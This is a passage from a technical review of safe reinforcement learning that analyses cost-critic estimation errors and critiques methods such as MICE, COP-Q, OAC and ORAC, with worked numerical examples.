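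Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $c^I = 2$. The critic estimates a cost of 2.0, but the recorded trajectory has a discounted cost of 3.0, so the error is −1.0. The term in brackets is $0.5 + 0.1/2 = 0.55$. At the first update, multiplying this by $\gamma^n = 0.99$ gives a new $\beta$ of 0.5445, which raises the added cost $\beta c^I$ from 1.0 to 1.09.

The factor $\gamma^n$ soon counteracts this correction. With the same numbers, a single update lowers $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.497 if it is the tenth and to 0.20 if it is the hundredth, even though the critic is still 1.0 too low. These reductions also compound, so without new corrections less than 1% of the starting weight is left after thirty updates.

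Recorded costs are also a noisy substitute for the true value. On the narrow route, an uneventful trip has a cost of zero, so the critic's correct estimate of 0.5 appears too high, and the agent lowers $\beta$. These errors average out over many trips only if some trips include an accident.

### Results on eight tasks

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. In the navigation tasks, a Point or Car robot either drove to goals among hazards or circled an area without leaving its boundaries. They trained each agent for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25 and ran each method six times. The main baselines were the PID Lagrangian method, CUP, and two methods that aim for zero violations by tracking a safety budget, Sauté and Simmer.

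On the navigation tasks, MICE had far fewer violations than the baselines and earned similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, MICE, Sauté and Simmer all stayed within the limit throughout training, but MICE earned more reward than the other two. The PID method earned more than MICE on one running task but exceeded the limit there. On two button-pressing tasks, MICE kept cost lower than CPO did for about the same reward. MICE also adapted to stricter limits of 15 and 0 on PointGoal1. These results are learning curves without totals, so it is hard to say how many unsafe steps MICE prevented.

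The best evidence about the memory comes from comparing each version of MICE with the method it extends. Both versions kept cost lower than the originals, at similar or better reward. The comparison with CPO isolates the memory's effect better, because some of the PID version's advantage could come from its altered controller, which also uses the critic's prediction.

On the same two goal tasks, MICE also did better than taking the larger of two cost estimates, which had left some underestimation. Its average bias was closer to zero, and it had fewer violations and earned more reward. This supports the idea that a remembered accident provides information that a second critic trained on the same data does not. But estimates can be inaccurate even when their average bias is close to zero. The penalty is largest near remembered dangers, so overestimates there could cancel underestimates elsewhere.

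Increasing the number of neighbours, $k$, also made the policy safer but slowed the computation, and Gao and colleagues used ten for every task. Part of the gain in safety may come from a larger penalty, since the highest possible intrinsic cost is $\sqrt{k}$ before normalisation. This maximum doubles when $k$ goes from 5 to 20, even if the extra neighbours add no new information about danger.

### What the constant penalties leave open

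Gao and colleagues tested whether added cost makes an agent more careful regardless of where it is added. They trained three agents with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 added to the cost everywhere. All three earned less reward than MICE, and none was as safe. Adding cost everywhere is therefore not enough to match MICE, at least with penalties of this size.

But the constants are very large. A cost of 3 on every step adds up to a discounted total of 300, which would exceed the limit of about 2.5 even with a weight of 0.01. CPO would then treat every policy as unsafe and take only recovery steps, which ignore reward. This would happen with 3, 5 and 15 alike, in which case the extra violations with 5 could be chance. Normalisation may have made the constants smaller in practice, but two of them still exceed the highest intrinsic cost that ten neighbours can produce.

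A constant of 0.05, or a lower cost limit, would be a fairer comparison. It should match the average size of MICE's penalty, so that only the placement of the penalty differs. Another control would fill the memory with randomly chosen states. If that agent were as safe as MICE, remembered danger would not explain the result. Comparing MICE with constants also cannot separate the penalty's two effects. A higher cost near hazards corrects low estimates, but it also discourages the robot from going there when the estimates are already right.

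### A convergence proof in which the penalty disappears

Gao and colleagues prove that MICE's critic converges to the true cost value. The proof requires a finite number of states, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, infinitely many visits to every entry, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. They split the error in each update into the usual value-learning error and the added cost $\beta c^I$. The first part shrinks by the standard argument, and the second goes to zero because of the factor $\gamma^n$.

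The critic converges because the penalty vanishes, and under the same conditions it would converge without any penalty. A tabular critic also averages away the noise that causes the underestimation, so the theorem covers a case in which the problem would go away by itself. It does not cover neural networks. The standard argument also requires a fixed policy, or targets that always use the lowest-cost action, but a constrained agent's policy keeps changing and weighs cost against reward.

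Gao and colleagues prove a result only about the critic, though they say it ensures that MICE reaches the optimal solution. Accurate cost values alone do not keep an agent within its limit.

### Whose visits count in the violation bound

A second theorem concerns the cost of the policy after an update:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is CPO's bound with the limit lowered by $I$, the expected discounted sum of $\beta c^I$. If the added cost averages 0.005 per step, $I$ is 0.5, and the bound equals CPO's with a limit of 2.0 instead of 2.5. A designer could get the same improvement without any memory by setting a stricter limit. The last term is still about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$ with these experiments' settings, so $I$ makes little difference unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

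The theorem defines $I$ along the trajectories of the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$. But the added cost in the proof comes from the constraint on the update, which averages over the states that the old policy $\pi_k$ visited. The last step replaces this average with $I$, although the two can differ.

The replacement is harmless if the new policy visits remembered dangers less often than the old one, because it then only loosens the bound. It fails if the new policy visits them more often. Suppose the added cost averages 0.005 per step under the old policy and 0.015 under the new one. The proof lowers the limit by 0.5, but the theorem states a reduction of 1.5. The extra protection stated in the theorem therefore increases as the new policy takes the robot into remembered dangers more often.

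Evaluating $I$ under the old policy corrects the statement and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged. Keeping the new policy would require another error term. If $m$ is the largest value of $\beta c^I$, the trust region limits the difference between the two averages to about $700m$. This bound is larger than $I$, which is at most $100m$, so the improvement over CPO would no longer be guaranteed.

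Like CPO's proof, this one assumes exact cost advantages, so it doesn't show how much the memory helps when the critic underestimates costs. The two theorems also conflict in the long run, because convergence requires the added cost to vanish, which makes $I$ vanish too and reduces the bound to CPO's.

### When the memory empties

MICE cannot penalise a danger before the robot has encountered it, so the first accident on the narrow route comes without warning, as it does with an ensemble or a CVaR limit. For domains such as driving, where accidents are too damaging to sample, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets and reweighting the records to match the current policy.

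MICE can also lose its record of an accident, because it refills its memory from the latest policy. If the robot takes the narrow route once per episode, 74% of thirty-episode batches contain no accident there. A batch with an accident fills the memory with up to 50 states from that batch. The next batch without an accident removes those states, leaving a trace of them only in the critic's weights.

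Gao and colleagues argue that their memory helps against the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. It does help from one update to the next, because the trust region keeps consecutive policies similar. Over many updates, though, the robot could drift back to a hazard that is no longer in the memory, much as the DQN did in Adventure Seeker. Intrinsic fear stores its danger states permanently, which is practical when catastrophes are rare. A robot that met a limit of 25 per episode for 10,000 episodes would collect up to 250,000 unsafe states, and comparing each of them with every step in a batch of 30,000 would take 7.5 billion distance calculations.

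As the policy improves, the memory holds fewer examples of danger. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call the general problem the safety paradox. A safer policy gathers fewer examples of violations, so the agent's danger estimates get worse and the policy becomes less safe again. Yang and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that an upper bound on the estimation error grows as the policy becomes safer. In nearly all of the 14 tasks they tested, with five runs each, violations made up less than 1% of the replay buffer late in training, and the agent still had sudden spikes in cost.

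The solution trains a second policy to break the constraint on purpose while staying close to the main one. This second policy gathers half of the data whenever the agent judges more than 95% of states to be safe. In most tasks, this raised the share of violations about tenfold. In the four tasks with error measurements, the danger estimates clustered much more tightly around the true values. The main policy had the lowest average cost of the nine algorithms compared. The method suits simulators, where extra accidents do no damage, but on a real robot it would cause the harm that safe exploration is supposed to prevent.

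### Similar states with different risks

MICE treats a state as dangerous if the numbers describing it are close to those of a known unsafe state. For the robot among hazards, these numbers are sensor readings, so the memory can still be useful when the layout changes. But similar readings may carry different risks. A robot standing still beside a hazard and one about to drive into it can differ only in speed. Two robots both about to hit a hazard can have very different readings because their goals lie in opposite directions. If the first pair is 0.1 apart and the second pair 1 apart, the first pair's kernel similarity is about ninety times higher.

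In *Learning From Failures*, Miao (2026) makes the related criticism that random projection does not preserve similarity in meaning, so agents can match only states that are very close. The ablation by Gao and colleagues does not address this because it compared compressed states with uncompressed ones, and both share the weakness if distance is a poor guide to risk.

Other researchers have replaced raw distance with learned quantities. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model to predict how many steps separate a state from one that incurs a cost. In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025), an agent learns how far apart two states are in time and earns a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited in the episode. That work concerns exploration for reward, but MICE could use the same measure to estimate how many steps separate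 a robot from a remembered accident. However, learning this distance would require data about dangers, and those dangers are rare.

The memory also depends on correct cost signals. Suppose a batch of 30,000 steps contains 750 unsafe ones, and a faulty sensor reports a cost on 1% of the safe steps. The agent then stores about 290 harmless states, 28% of its memory, and penalises the robot for approaching any of them. Gao and colleagues propose storing states by their expected cumulative cost instead, so a single false reading matters less. But the agent would have to estimate that cost, and if it used its critic, the memory would be most likely to miss the states whose danger the critic underestimates most.

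### Related methods and outside evidence

Independent evidence on MICE is scarce, but Miao has tested a similar memory of failures. The agent stores the last steps before a robot falls, along with a learned representation of each state and action. Before each move, it draws five or ten candidate actions and picks the one that scores best on low predicted risk and distance from similar past failures. The memory directly affects which action the robot takes and leaves the cost and reward unchanged.

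Between 200,000 and 300,000 steps into training, a simulated humanoid's episodes averaged 829 of a possible 1,000 steps with the memory and 431 without it. A real two-legged robot climbed a staircase in about seven seconds using a policy trained in simulation with the memory. The policy trained without it performed too poorly in simulation to be tried on the real robot. These experiments measured reward and falls rather than cost against a limit, so they support remembering failures in general but do not test MICE's correction of cost estimates.

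The results were sensitive to how similar a state had to be before the agent recalled a failure. On the Hopper, a distance threshold of 0.01 gave so few matches that early learning was much slower, while 0.50 made the agent too cautious and lowered its best return. Miao used 0.03. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez and Sahin (2025) varied the threshold at which a memory-based fear response activates and produced a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders. In MICE, $\xi$ plays a similar role by setting how quickly the penalty fades with distance, though without a cut-off. Gao and colleagues took the value of $\xi$ from an earlier exploration method.

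Li and colleagues describe MICE as making the critic deliberately overestimate risk around unsafe states, and suggest that off-policy methods, where the case against underestimation is strongest, could adopt the idea. An off-policy agent could also draw its memory from the whole replay buffer to remember old dangers for longer. But many off-policy methods have no trust region to keep the policy near the states in memory, so the agent would need another way to decide which old dangers still matter.

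## How estimation errors make an agent too cautious

Most corrections for underestimated costs work by raising the estimate, and any of them can raise it too far. The agent then stays well within its limit but gives up reward that it could have earned safely. Accident counts do not show this lost reward. In the overtaking scenario that Li and colleagues used to test driving agents, two of the algorithms had 97 and 99 collisions in 2,000 test drives. But the first also reached the 60-second time limit before arriving at its destination in 887 of those drives, while the second never ran out of time. Each was trained only once, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance.

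### Two routes to the same mistake

A constrained agent favours actions with a high score $\hat Q_R - \lambda \hat Q_C$, so it can reject a good, safe action if it overestimates the cost or underestimates the reward. If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 2, overestimating the cost by 1 lowers the score by 2, while underestimating the reward by 1 lowers it by 1.

The multiplier can compensate for an overestimated cost but not for an underestimated reward. If it follows measured costs, it falls while the agent is under its limit, so the overestimate has less and less effect, and none at $\lambda = 0$. A multiplier that follows the critic's estimates does not reduce the effect in this way, as in the earlier example with a bias of +8. An underestimated reward lowers the score by the same amount whatever the multiplier is.

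### Why high cost estimates outlast low ones

Suppose the robot can drive through either of two gaps between hazards, or wait. Each gap has a reward value of 6.5, and waiting has a reward and a cost of zero. The true cost value is 4 for the left gap, which is above the limit of 2.5, and 2 for the right gap. The critic's initial estimates swap these two costs. The multiplier is 2, and each batch of driving through a gap halves the error in that gap's cost estimate.

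| Gap | True cost | True score | First estimate | First score | Estimate after two batches | Score after two batches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left | 4 | −1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 | 4 | −1.5 |

The robot drives through the left gap because its estimated cost is low. The violations reveal the error, and after two batches the robot stops using that gap. It has collected no data on the right gap, so its cost estimate for that gap is still 2 too high. Both gaps now score below zero, so the robot waits, even though the right gap is safe.

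A falling multiplier doesn't help much. The left gap becomes attractive again once $\lambda$ drops below 1.86, but the right gap only does below 1.63, so the robot returns to the left gap and breaks its limit again. The estimate for the left gap climbs towards 4 but never passes it, so the right gap never scores higher. One overestimate has made the robot both too cautious and unsafe. Real agents can escape this because they act partly at random, and because a neural network also adjusts its estimate for the right gap when it learns about similar places. Both processes are slow if the safe action is very different from what the robot usually does.

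Low estimates don't always get corrected quickly either. On the narrow route, where each trip has a 1% risk of an accident, the first accident takes a hundred trips on average.

Psychologists and economists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it occurs even if a learner only tries an option less often after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. His numerical example uses payoffs, but it also applies to costs with the signs reversed. Suppose the robot drives a new route twice. If the average cost is below the true mean, it drives the route ten more times; otherwise, it drives it only once more. An initial error of 1.0 in the average shrinks on average to one-sixth after ten more trips, but only to two-thirds after one. Averaged over all possible histories, the robot's final cost estimate is 0.14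 standard deviations too high, even though it recorded every cost correctly. If it abandons the route entirely after a bad start, his formula gives a bias of 0.24 standard deviations.

Denrell proves that this kind of bias arises for any distribution of payoffs, as long as better early results lead to more trials. Bayesian learners, who account for sample size, are right on average, but most of them are still too pessimistic when payoffs are normally distributed. The bias disappears as the number of trials grows, but it remains for a route that the robot has abandoned, because the robot no longer tries it.

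Bias curves mostly don't show these errors, because researchers compare the critic's estimates with outcomes under the current policy, which avoids the affected actions. A critic can therefore underestimate cost on the routes the robot drives, as the measurements showed, and overestimate it on routes the robot has stopped taking.

Gao and colleagues see an advantage in the asymmetry because an estimate that is too high keeps the agent away from a real hazard. This is a fair argument for overestimating where the danger is known, but an agent that stays away can't discover that its estimate is too high.

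### An agent that paced up and down

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes an experiment in which early failures made a DQN agent treat every place as dangerous. The agent had to cross a small grid-world island to a goal without stepping into water, which ended the episode with a penalty. Each episode used one of four maps, so the agent could not memorise a route. After falling in during early exploration, it gave low values to all states, whether or not they were near water. It settled into moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit, which kept it safe but meant it rarely reached the goal.

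A second agent also received the distance to the nearest water cell. It learned to give low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells three steps away, kept exploring, and found the goal.

In this task, danger is penalized through the reward rather than tracked by a separate cost critic, so overestimating risk and underestimating reward are the same error. The researchers blame the lasting influence of early penalties, but the second agent's success suggests a further cause. Both agents could fall into the water early on, but only the second could easily tell which cells the penalty applied to. On four simulated robot and driving tasks, where agents had to learn to predict how close danger was, this extra information made them safer during training and faster to learn. An agent can therefore become less cautious without becoming less safe if it gains a better idea of where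 the danger is.

### When the smaller of two reward estimates is too small

The standard correction for overestimated rewards, used in TD3 and many versions of SAC, is to take the smaller of two critics' estimates. This causes underestimation instead. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) calls the result pessimistic underexploration.

Suppose the two critics estimate a familiar action at 5.0 and 5.2, and an unfamiliar one, truly worth 6, at 4 and 8. If the agent uses the smaller estimates, it compares 5.0 with 4 and chooses the familiar action. The critics get no new data on the unfamiliar action, so their estimates of it stay far apart. If the agent uses the larger estimates, it compares 5.2 with 8 and tries the unfamiliar action. The estimates then move towards 6, and the agent has found a better action. Overestimates of reward tend to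 correct themselves, as do underestimates of cost.

With continuous actions, the agent can get stuck on a false peak, an action that looks best only because the estimates around it are too low. The actor moves its average action to the peak and narrows its spread, even though only actions further away would show that the peak is false. SAC rewards the agent for acting randomly, which keeps the spread from shrinking to zero but doesn't direct it toward more useful actions. Ciosek and colleagues plotted SAC's critic in six randomly chosen states of the Ant task and point to one plot as an example. It shows a narrow policy centered on a peak, but it doesn't show the true values, so we can only infer that the peak is false.

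Ciosek and colleagues' algorithm explores with an upper estimate of future reward but trains the actor and critics with a lower one. On the Humanoid, it reached an average return of 5,033 against 4,586 for SAC, a gain of about 10% that was well outside the margin of error. It did somewhat better than SAC on the Ant and no better on the Walker, and the results on the HalfCheetah varied too much to tell. When they changed only the exploration target, from the upper estimate to the lower one, performance fell clearly on the Humanoid but little or not at all elsewhere. Pessimism about reward therefore seems to have been a modest problem on most of these tasks. They all reward the robot at every step, and the problem is probably worse where the only large reward is at a distant goal.

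Too much optimism wastes data as well. Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Realistic Actor-Critic* that an upper estimate also draws the agent to uncertain actions that are in fact poor, and that the right balance differs between tasks. They trained a family of policies in one network, each with a different degree of optimism, and report a 25% higher return than SAC on the Humanoid task. Neither group included a cost limit, under which some of the uncertain actions would be dangerous.

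### Two paths and an agent that took neither

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a case in which a cautious agent failed to find a solution that was both safe and rewarding. The agent starts in one corner of a maze and can reach the goal by two paths:

- The short path passes a guard post. It has a cost of 2 if the guard is away and 20 if the guard is there, which the agent cannot see in advance.
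- The long path always has a cost of 4.

The cost limit is 5. With a 15% chance of meeting the guard, the short path has an average cost of $0.85 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 20 = 4.7$, so an agent that limits only the average may take it. With a 10% chance, the average is 3.8. But the researchers wanted the agent to keep the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes within the limit. That average is 20 on the short path at either probability, so only the long path is acceptable.

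Each algorithm had ten training runs of 500,000 steps. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the average outcome, took the short path every time. Worst-Case SAC, which limits the worst outcomes, found the long path in six runs when the guard was there 15% of the time, and in only three when the guard was there 10% of the time. In the run that the paper illustrates, Worst-Case SAC took neither path and never reached the goal. ORAC, an extension of Worst-Case SAC that explores more optimistically, found the long path in all ten runs at 15% and in eight at 10%.

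The researchers reason that Worst-Case SAC explored the long path too little because it overestimated the path's cost. An overestimate of just over 1 would be enough to put the path above the limit. However, they did not measure the estimate, and underestimating the reward could produce the same behaviour. The agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal. It therefore loses 32 points if it stays away from the goal, and even a slow walk there would leave it 16 points better off. An agent that has hardly ever reached the goal by the long path has no way to learn this. The researchers had to add a small bonus in a corner along the long path because agents explored that path too little in early experiments. ORAC is optimistic about both reward and cost, so its success doesn't show which of the two estimates was the problem.

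### Being pessimistic about reward and cost at once

Many constrained algorithms use a low estimate for reward and a high one for cost. Both adjustments are largest for unfamiliar actions, and together they can produce a combination that none of the critics predicts. Suppose three networks, each of which estimates both quantities, assess an unfamiliar route with a multiplier of 2:

| Network | Reward | Cost | Score |
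|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Lowest reward with highest cost | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The networks' estimates of the route's speed and danger differ, but each network gives it a score of 6. An agent that combines the lowest reward estimate, from network A, with the highest cost estimate, from network C, scores the route at 2 and would choose a familiar route with a score of 4 instead.

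Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, try to avoid this double penalty by taking into account how the two errors move together. Their method, Cholesky-Ordered Projection Q-learning, trains three such networks. From their outputs it computes the mean estimates $\mu_S$ for safety and $\mu_R$ for reward, the standard deviations $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_R$, and the correlation $\rho$ between the two. Here safety is something to maximise, such as staying upright. The adjusted estimates are

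$$\begin{pmatrix} Q'_S \\ Q'_R \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu_S \\ \mu_R \end{pmatrix} - k \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_S & 0 \\ \rho\,\sigma_R & \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sigma_R \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_S \\ u_R \end{pmatrix}.$$

$k$ sets the overall pessimism, and $u_S$ and $u_R$ are the weights of the two objectives, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The square matrix is the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix, the triangular matrix that gives the covariance matrix when multiplied by its own transpose. Safety is in the top row, which contains a zero, so the safety penalty depends only on the uncertainty about safety. The reward penalty, in the bottom row, also depends on the correlation.

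If both objectives count equally, $u_S = u_R = 1/\sqrt2$. The safety estimate is then always $0.71\,k\sigma_S$ below the mean. The reward estimate is below its mean by $k\sigma_R$ times the factor

$$\frac{\rho + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\sqrt2}.$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Reward penalty factor |
|---:|---:|
| +0.41 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.41 | 0.36 |
| −0.71 | 0 |
| −0.90 | −0.33 |

A negative correlation means that the objectives conflict, since networks that predict more reward also predict less safety. A pessimistic safety estimate then already implies a somewhat optimistic reward estimate, so the reward penalty shrinks. Li and colleagues measured an average correlation of −0.41 for the Humanoid while it was learning, and at that value the penalty is half what it is at zero correlation. Below −0.71, the method raises the reward estimate above the mean.

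### The sign when safety is a cost

With a cost limit, the first objective is a cost $C$ to minimise, and the weights become $(-\lambda, 1)/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$. The minus sign turns the safety penalty into an increase in estimated cost:

$$Q'_C = \mu_C + k\,\sigma_C\,\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}, \qquad Q'_R = \mu_R - k\,\sigma_R\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} - \lambda\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}.$$

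The cost estimate goes up, as it should. When the critics are equally noisy, its margin contains the same fraction as the underestimation formula, so the margin is zero when $\lambda$ is zero and grows with $\lambda$, as the bias does. CAL instead adds its full margin whatever the value of $\lambda$.

The sign of the correlation $\rho$ now has the opposite meaning, so reward and cost conflict when $\rho$ is positive. When $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = +0.41$, the reward penalty factor is 0.36. In the example with three networks, $\rho = +1$. With $k = 1$, COP-Q raises the estimated cost from 2.0 to 2.7, above the limit of 2.5, and the estimated reward from 10 to 11.5. The route's score stays at 6, and the agent is still cautious about whether the route meets the limit.

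This makes one of the paper's arguments hard to check. For the tasks with a cost limit, Li and colleagues report mostly negative correlations, down to −0.39 for the Humanoid, and present them as a sign of conflict. That is correct if they reversed the sign of the cost before computing the correlations, but they don't state whether they did. If they did not, the factor for the Humanoid at $\lambda = 1$ would be 0.93 instead of 0.38, and COP-Q would have made the agent more pessimistic about reward.

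### Falls, costs and returns

The first experiment had no cost limit. Four robots learned to run, and a fall ended the episode. The baselines were versions of SAC that differed in how they made their estimates pessimistic. The table gives the number of falls in 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared critics, lower estimate for each objective | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
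| Separate critics, lower estimate for each objective | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Shared critics, lower combined estimate | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

The dramatic Humanoid result mainly reflects learning speed. A robot that falls in more than 90% of its episodes has not learned to stay upright, whereas the robot trained with COP-Q had. The third baseline also failed on the Humanoid, even though it isn't overly pessimistic about reward, so over-caution cannot be the whole explanation. The "safety" signal also included forward speed, leaving energy use as the only other objective.

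It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the correlation. Three networks, the minimum needed to estimate it, give only a very rough estimate. If their errors were independent and Gaussian, the estimated correlation would be below −0.71 a quarter of the time, and the method would then raise the reward estimate even though the true correlation was zero. With $k = 1$, the average reward penalty would be $0.33\sigma$, compared with $0.56\sigma$ for the smaller of two critics, so COP-Q would be less pessimistic about reward even with no correlation to exploit. Testing a version with the correlation fixed at zero would separate this effect from that of the correlation. The gains were largest for the Humanoid, which had the strongest correlation, and small for the Walker and the Ant, where it was close to zero. This pattern supports the paper's explanation, but the Humanoid is also the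 hardest of the four robots to control.

In the experiments with cost limits, some agents took too much risk and others were too cautious. On the running tasks, SAC-Lagrangian with a single cost critic exceeded its limit with three of the four robots. CAL and SACLag-UCB, a version of SAC-Lagrangian with a cautious cost estimate, were safer but learned more slowly, especially on the Hopper and the Humanoid. On four navigation tasks with a limit of 10, CAL and SACLag-UCB ended with a cost near zero and a much lower return than COP-Q, which stayed below or close to the limit. CAL was this cautious even when reduced to one update per step. COP-Q is simpler than ORAC and matched its return on three of the four navigation tasks.

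COP-Q uses CAL's quadratic penalty, so that penalty alone can't explain CAL's weaker results. The remaining differences are the cost margin and the reward penalty. Li and colleagues credit COP-Q's smaller reward penalty, but a smaller cost margin could also have let the robot drive closer to hazards.

When Li and colleagues reduced the safety signal to 1 for each step upright and 0 for a fall, COP-Q was no safer than separate critics, and training became unstable for the Hopper and the Humanoid. With this signal, the networks' safety predictions are almost identical while their reward predictions still differ, which makes the Cholesky factor very sensitive to small errors. If the reward estimates vary 100 times as much as the safety estimates and the two are uncorrelated, a 1% error in the covariance matrix can cause an error of up to 100% in the factor. Sparse signals do not always cause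 this instability, since training was stable in navigation, where costs are also rare and binary. But like CAL, COP-Q adds no margin where every network predicts a cost of zero.

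## Exploring for reward without exceeding the cost limit

An agent can also become less cautious by changing how it gathers data. An off-policy agent can use an exploration policy to try actions with uncertain estimates, while the target policy, which it will eventually use, stays cautious. As before, the exploration policy could exceed the cost limit, because the usual multiplier constrains only the target policy's costs.

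### Why use two policies

The target policy should take actions the agent believes are good and safe, while the exploration policy should take actions whose results will improve the critics. SAC and TD3 already separate the two slightly, since they add randomness during training and remove it for evaluation.

Ciosek and colleagues argue that this kind of randomness wastes data. A policy changes gradually, so if the robot's average steering angle has been drifting left, older policies have already tried the angles to the right. Half of the random actions still go there, because a bell curve produces actions equally often on both sides of its average.

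A second policy can also make data collection safer. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), a guide policy that has learned to behave safely on a related task gathers the first data, then gradually hands control to a student policy that learns the new task. The student also gets an incentive to imitate the guide, which can work better than starting the student as a copy of it. However, the related task must have the same costs as the new one, and the reported data savings don't include the data used to train the guide.

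### Shifting the average action

Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), the algorithm by Ciosek and colleagues, moves the average action towards a higher estimated reward before each step. Its upper estimate is $\mu_R + \beta\sigma_R$, where $\mu_R$ is the mean of two reward critics, $\sigma_R$ is their disagreement and $\beta$ sets the optimism. With $g$ for the gradient of this estimate at the target policy's average action $\mu_T$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the policy's random actions, the exploration policy's average action is

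$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g}}.$$

The spread stays the same. The constant $\delta$ is the largest permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and it fixes the size of the shift at $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations. Suppose the robot's driving force has a standard deviation of 0.3 and its steering 0.1, and the upper estimate rises equally fast with both. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shift is 0.285 in driving force and 0.032 in steering, so the robot explores mostly by changing its driving force, which already varies more.

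The shift is limited because the gradient describes the upper estimate accurately only near the current action, and because a small shift is less likely to cause a disaster. The critics still train on the lower estimate, so the upper one affects them only through the data the robot collects. On the Ant, performance was good for a wide range of values of $\delta$.

OAC has no cost limit, and even a small shift in the average action can cause many more unsafe steps near a hazard. In an earlier example, random variation pushed the robot into a hazard on 4% of steps, or 40 times per episode. If the variation follows a bell curve, the hazard begins 1.75 standard deviations from the average action. Shifting the average one standard deviation towards the hazard raises the share to 23%, or about 230 unsafe steps per episode. Shifting it the same distance away lowers the number to about 3.

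### ORAC's optimism about cost

McCarthy and colleagues added costs to this scheme in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), trains its target policy in the same way as Worst-Case SAC, which limits the average cost of the worst episodes. Its exploration policy shifts the average action towards a higher value of

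$$\hat Q_R^{\text{high}} - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C^{\text{low}}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (d - \hat Q_C^{\text{low}})\big).$$

The high reward estimate is the same as in OAC. For the low cost estimate, several critics each predict the quantiles of future cost. ORAC takes the critics' mean prediction for each quantile, subtracts a multiple of their disagreement, and then averages the highest quantiles. This gives an optimistic estimate of the tail of the cost distribution.

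ORAC recomputes the cost weight $\bar\lambda$ at every step from a low estimate of the cost. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a limit of 2.5, an estimate of 3.0 raises the weight to 1.0, and an estimate of 2.2 lowers it to 0.2. An estimate of 2.0 or below reduces it to zero, so the robot explores for reward alone. The effective multiplier in CAL, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, has the same formula when the penalty strength is 1, but CAL uses a high cost estimate, averaged over a batch.

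Using a low cost estimate matters most when the critics' estimates differ widely. Suppose their estimates of the tail cost of an unfamiliar action average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. ORAC subtracts 0.8 and treats the action as costing 2.2, which is within the limit. If the true cost is also within the limit, the robot discovers a safe option that a cautious agent would have missed, but if not, it incurs the higher cost.

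*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes the opposite approach, using an algorithm that is optimistic about uncertain rewards but pessimistic about uncertain costs. The algorithm starts from a baseline policy already known to be safe. It is the more natural choice when the cost limit applies during training, but many agents have no safe policy to start from.

ORAC's shift is also largest when the critics have had the least training. With the paper's formula and settings, the shift starts at four standard deviations and falls steadily to zero over training. In the example above, a shift of four standard deviations towards the hazard would put the robot inside it on 99% of steps.

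### ORAC on navigation and a building's energy

McCarthy and colleagues compared ORAC with Worst-Case SAC on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten training runs of 5 million steps each. The limit of 10 applied to the tail cost, which is the average cost of either the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes. The table gives reward, mean cost and tail cost.

| Algorithm | Tail | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
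|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-Case SAC | half | 33.8 / 5.0 / 8.7 | 14.2 / 6.7 / 11.9 |
| ORAC | half | 34.2 / 4.9 / 8.9 | 13.9 / 5.4 / 9.6 |
| Worst-Case SAC | quarter | 32.1 / 3.9 / 10.6 | 10.1 / 4.7 / 11.4 |
| ORAC | quarter | 32.8 / 3.9 / 10.0 | 11.2 / 4.7 / 12.7 |

ORAC and Worst-Case SAC are hard to tell apart here because the runs varied so much that none of these differences reaches twice its standard error. ORAC did earn more reward during most of training, which suggests that it learned faster.

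A change to the baseline, Worst-Case SAC, made a larger difference than the exploration policy did. The baseline originally had worst-half costs of 14.3 and 25.8 on the two tasks. Calculating the tail cost differently reduced these to 9.0 and 13.0 in five runs, and McCarthy and colleagues used the improved version for both algorithms.

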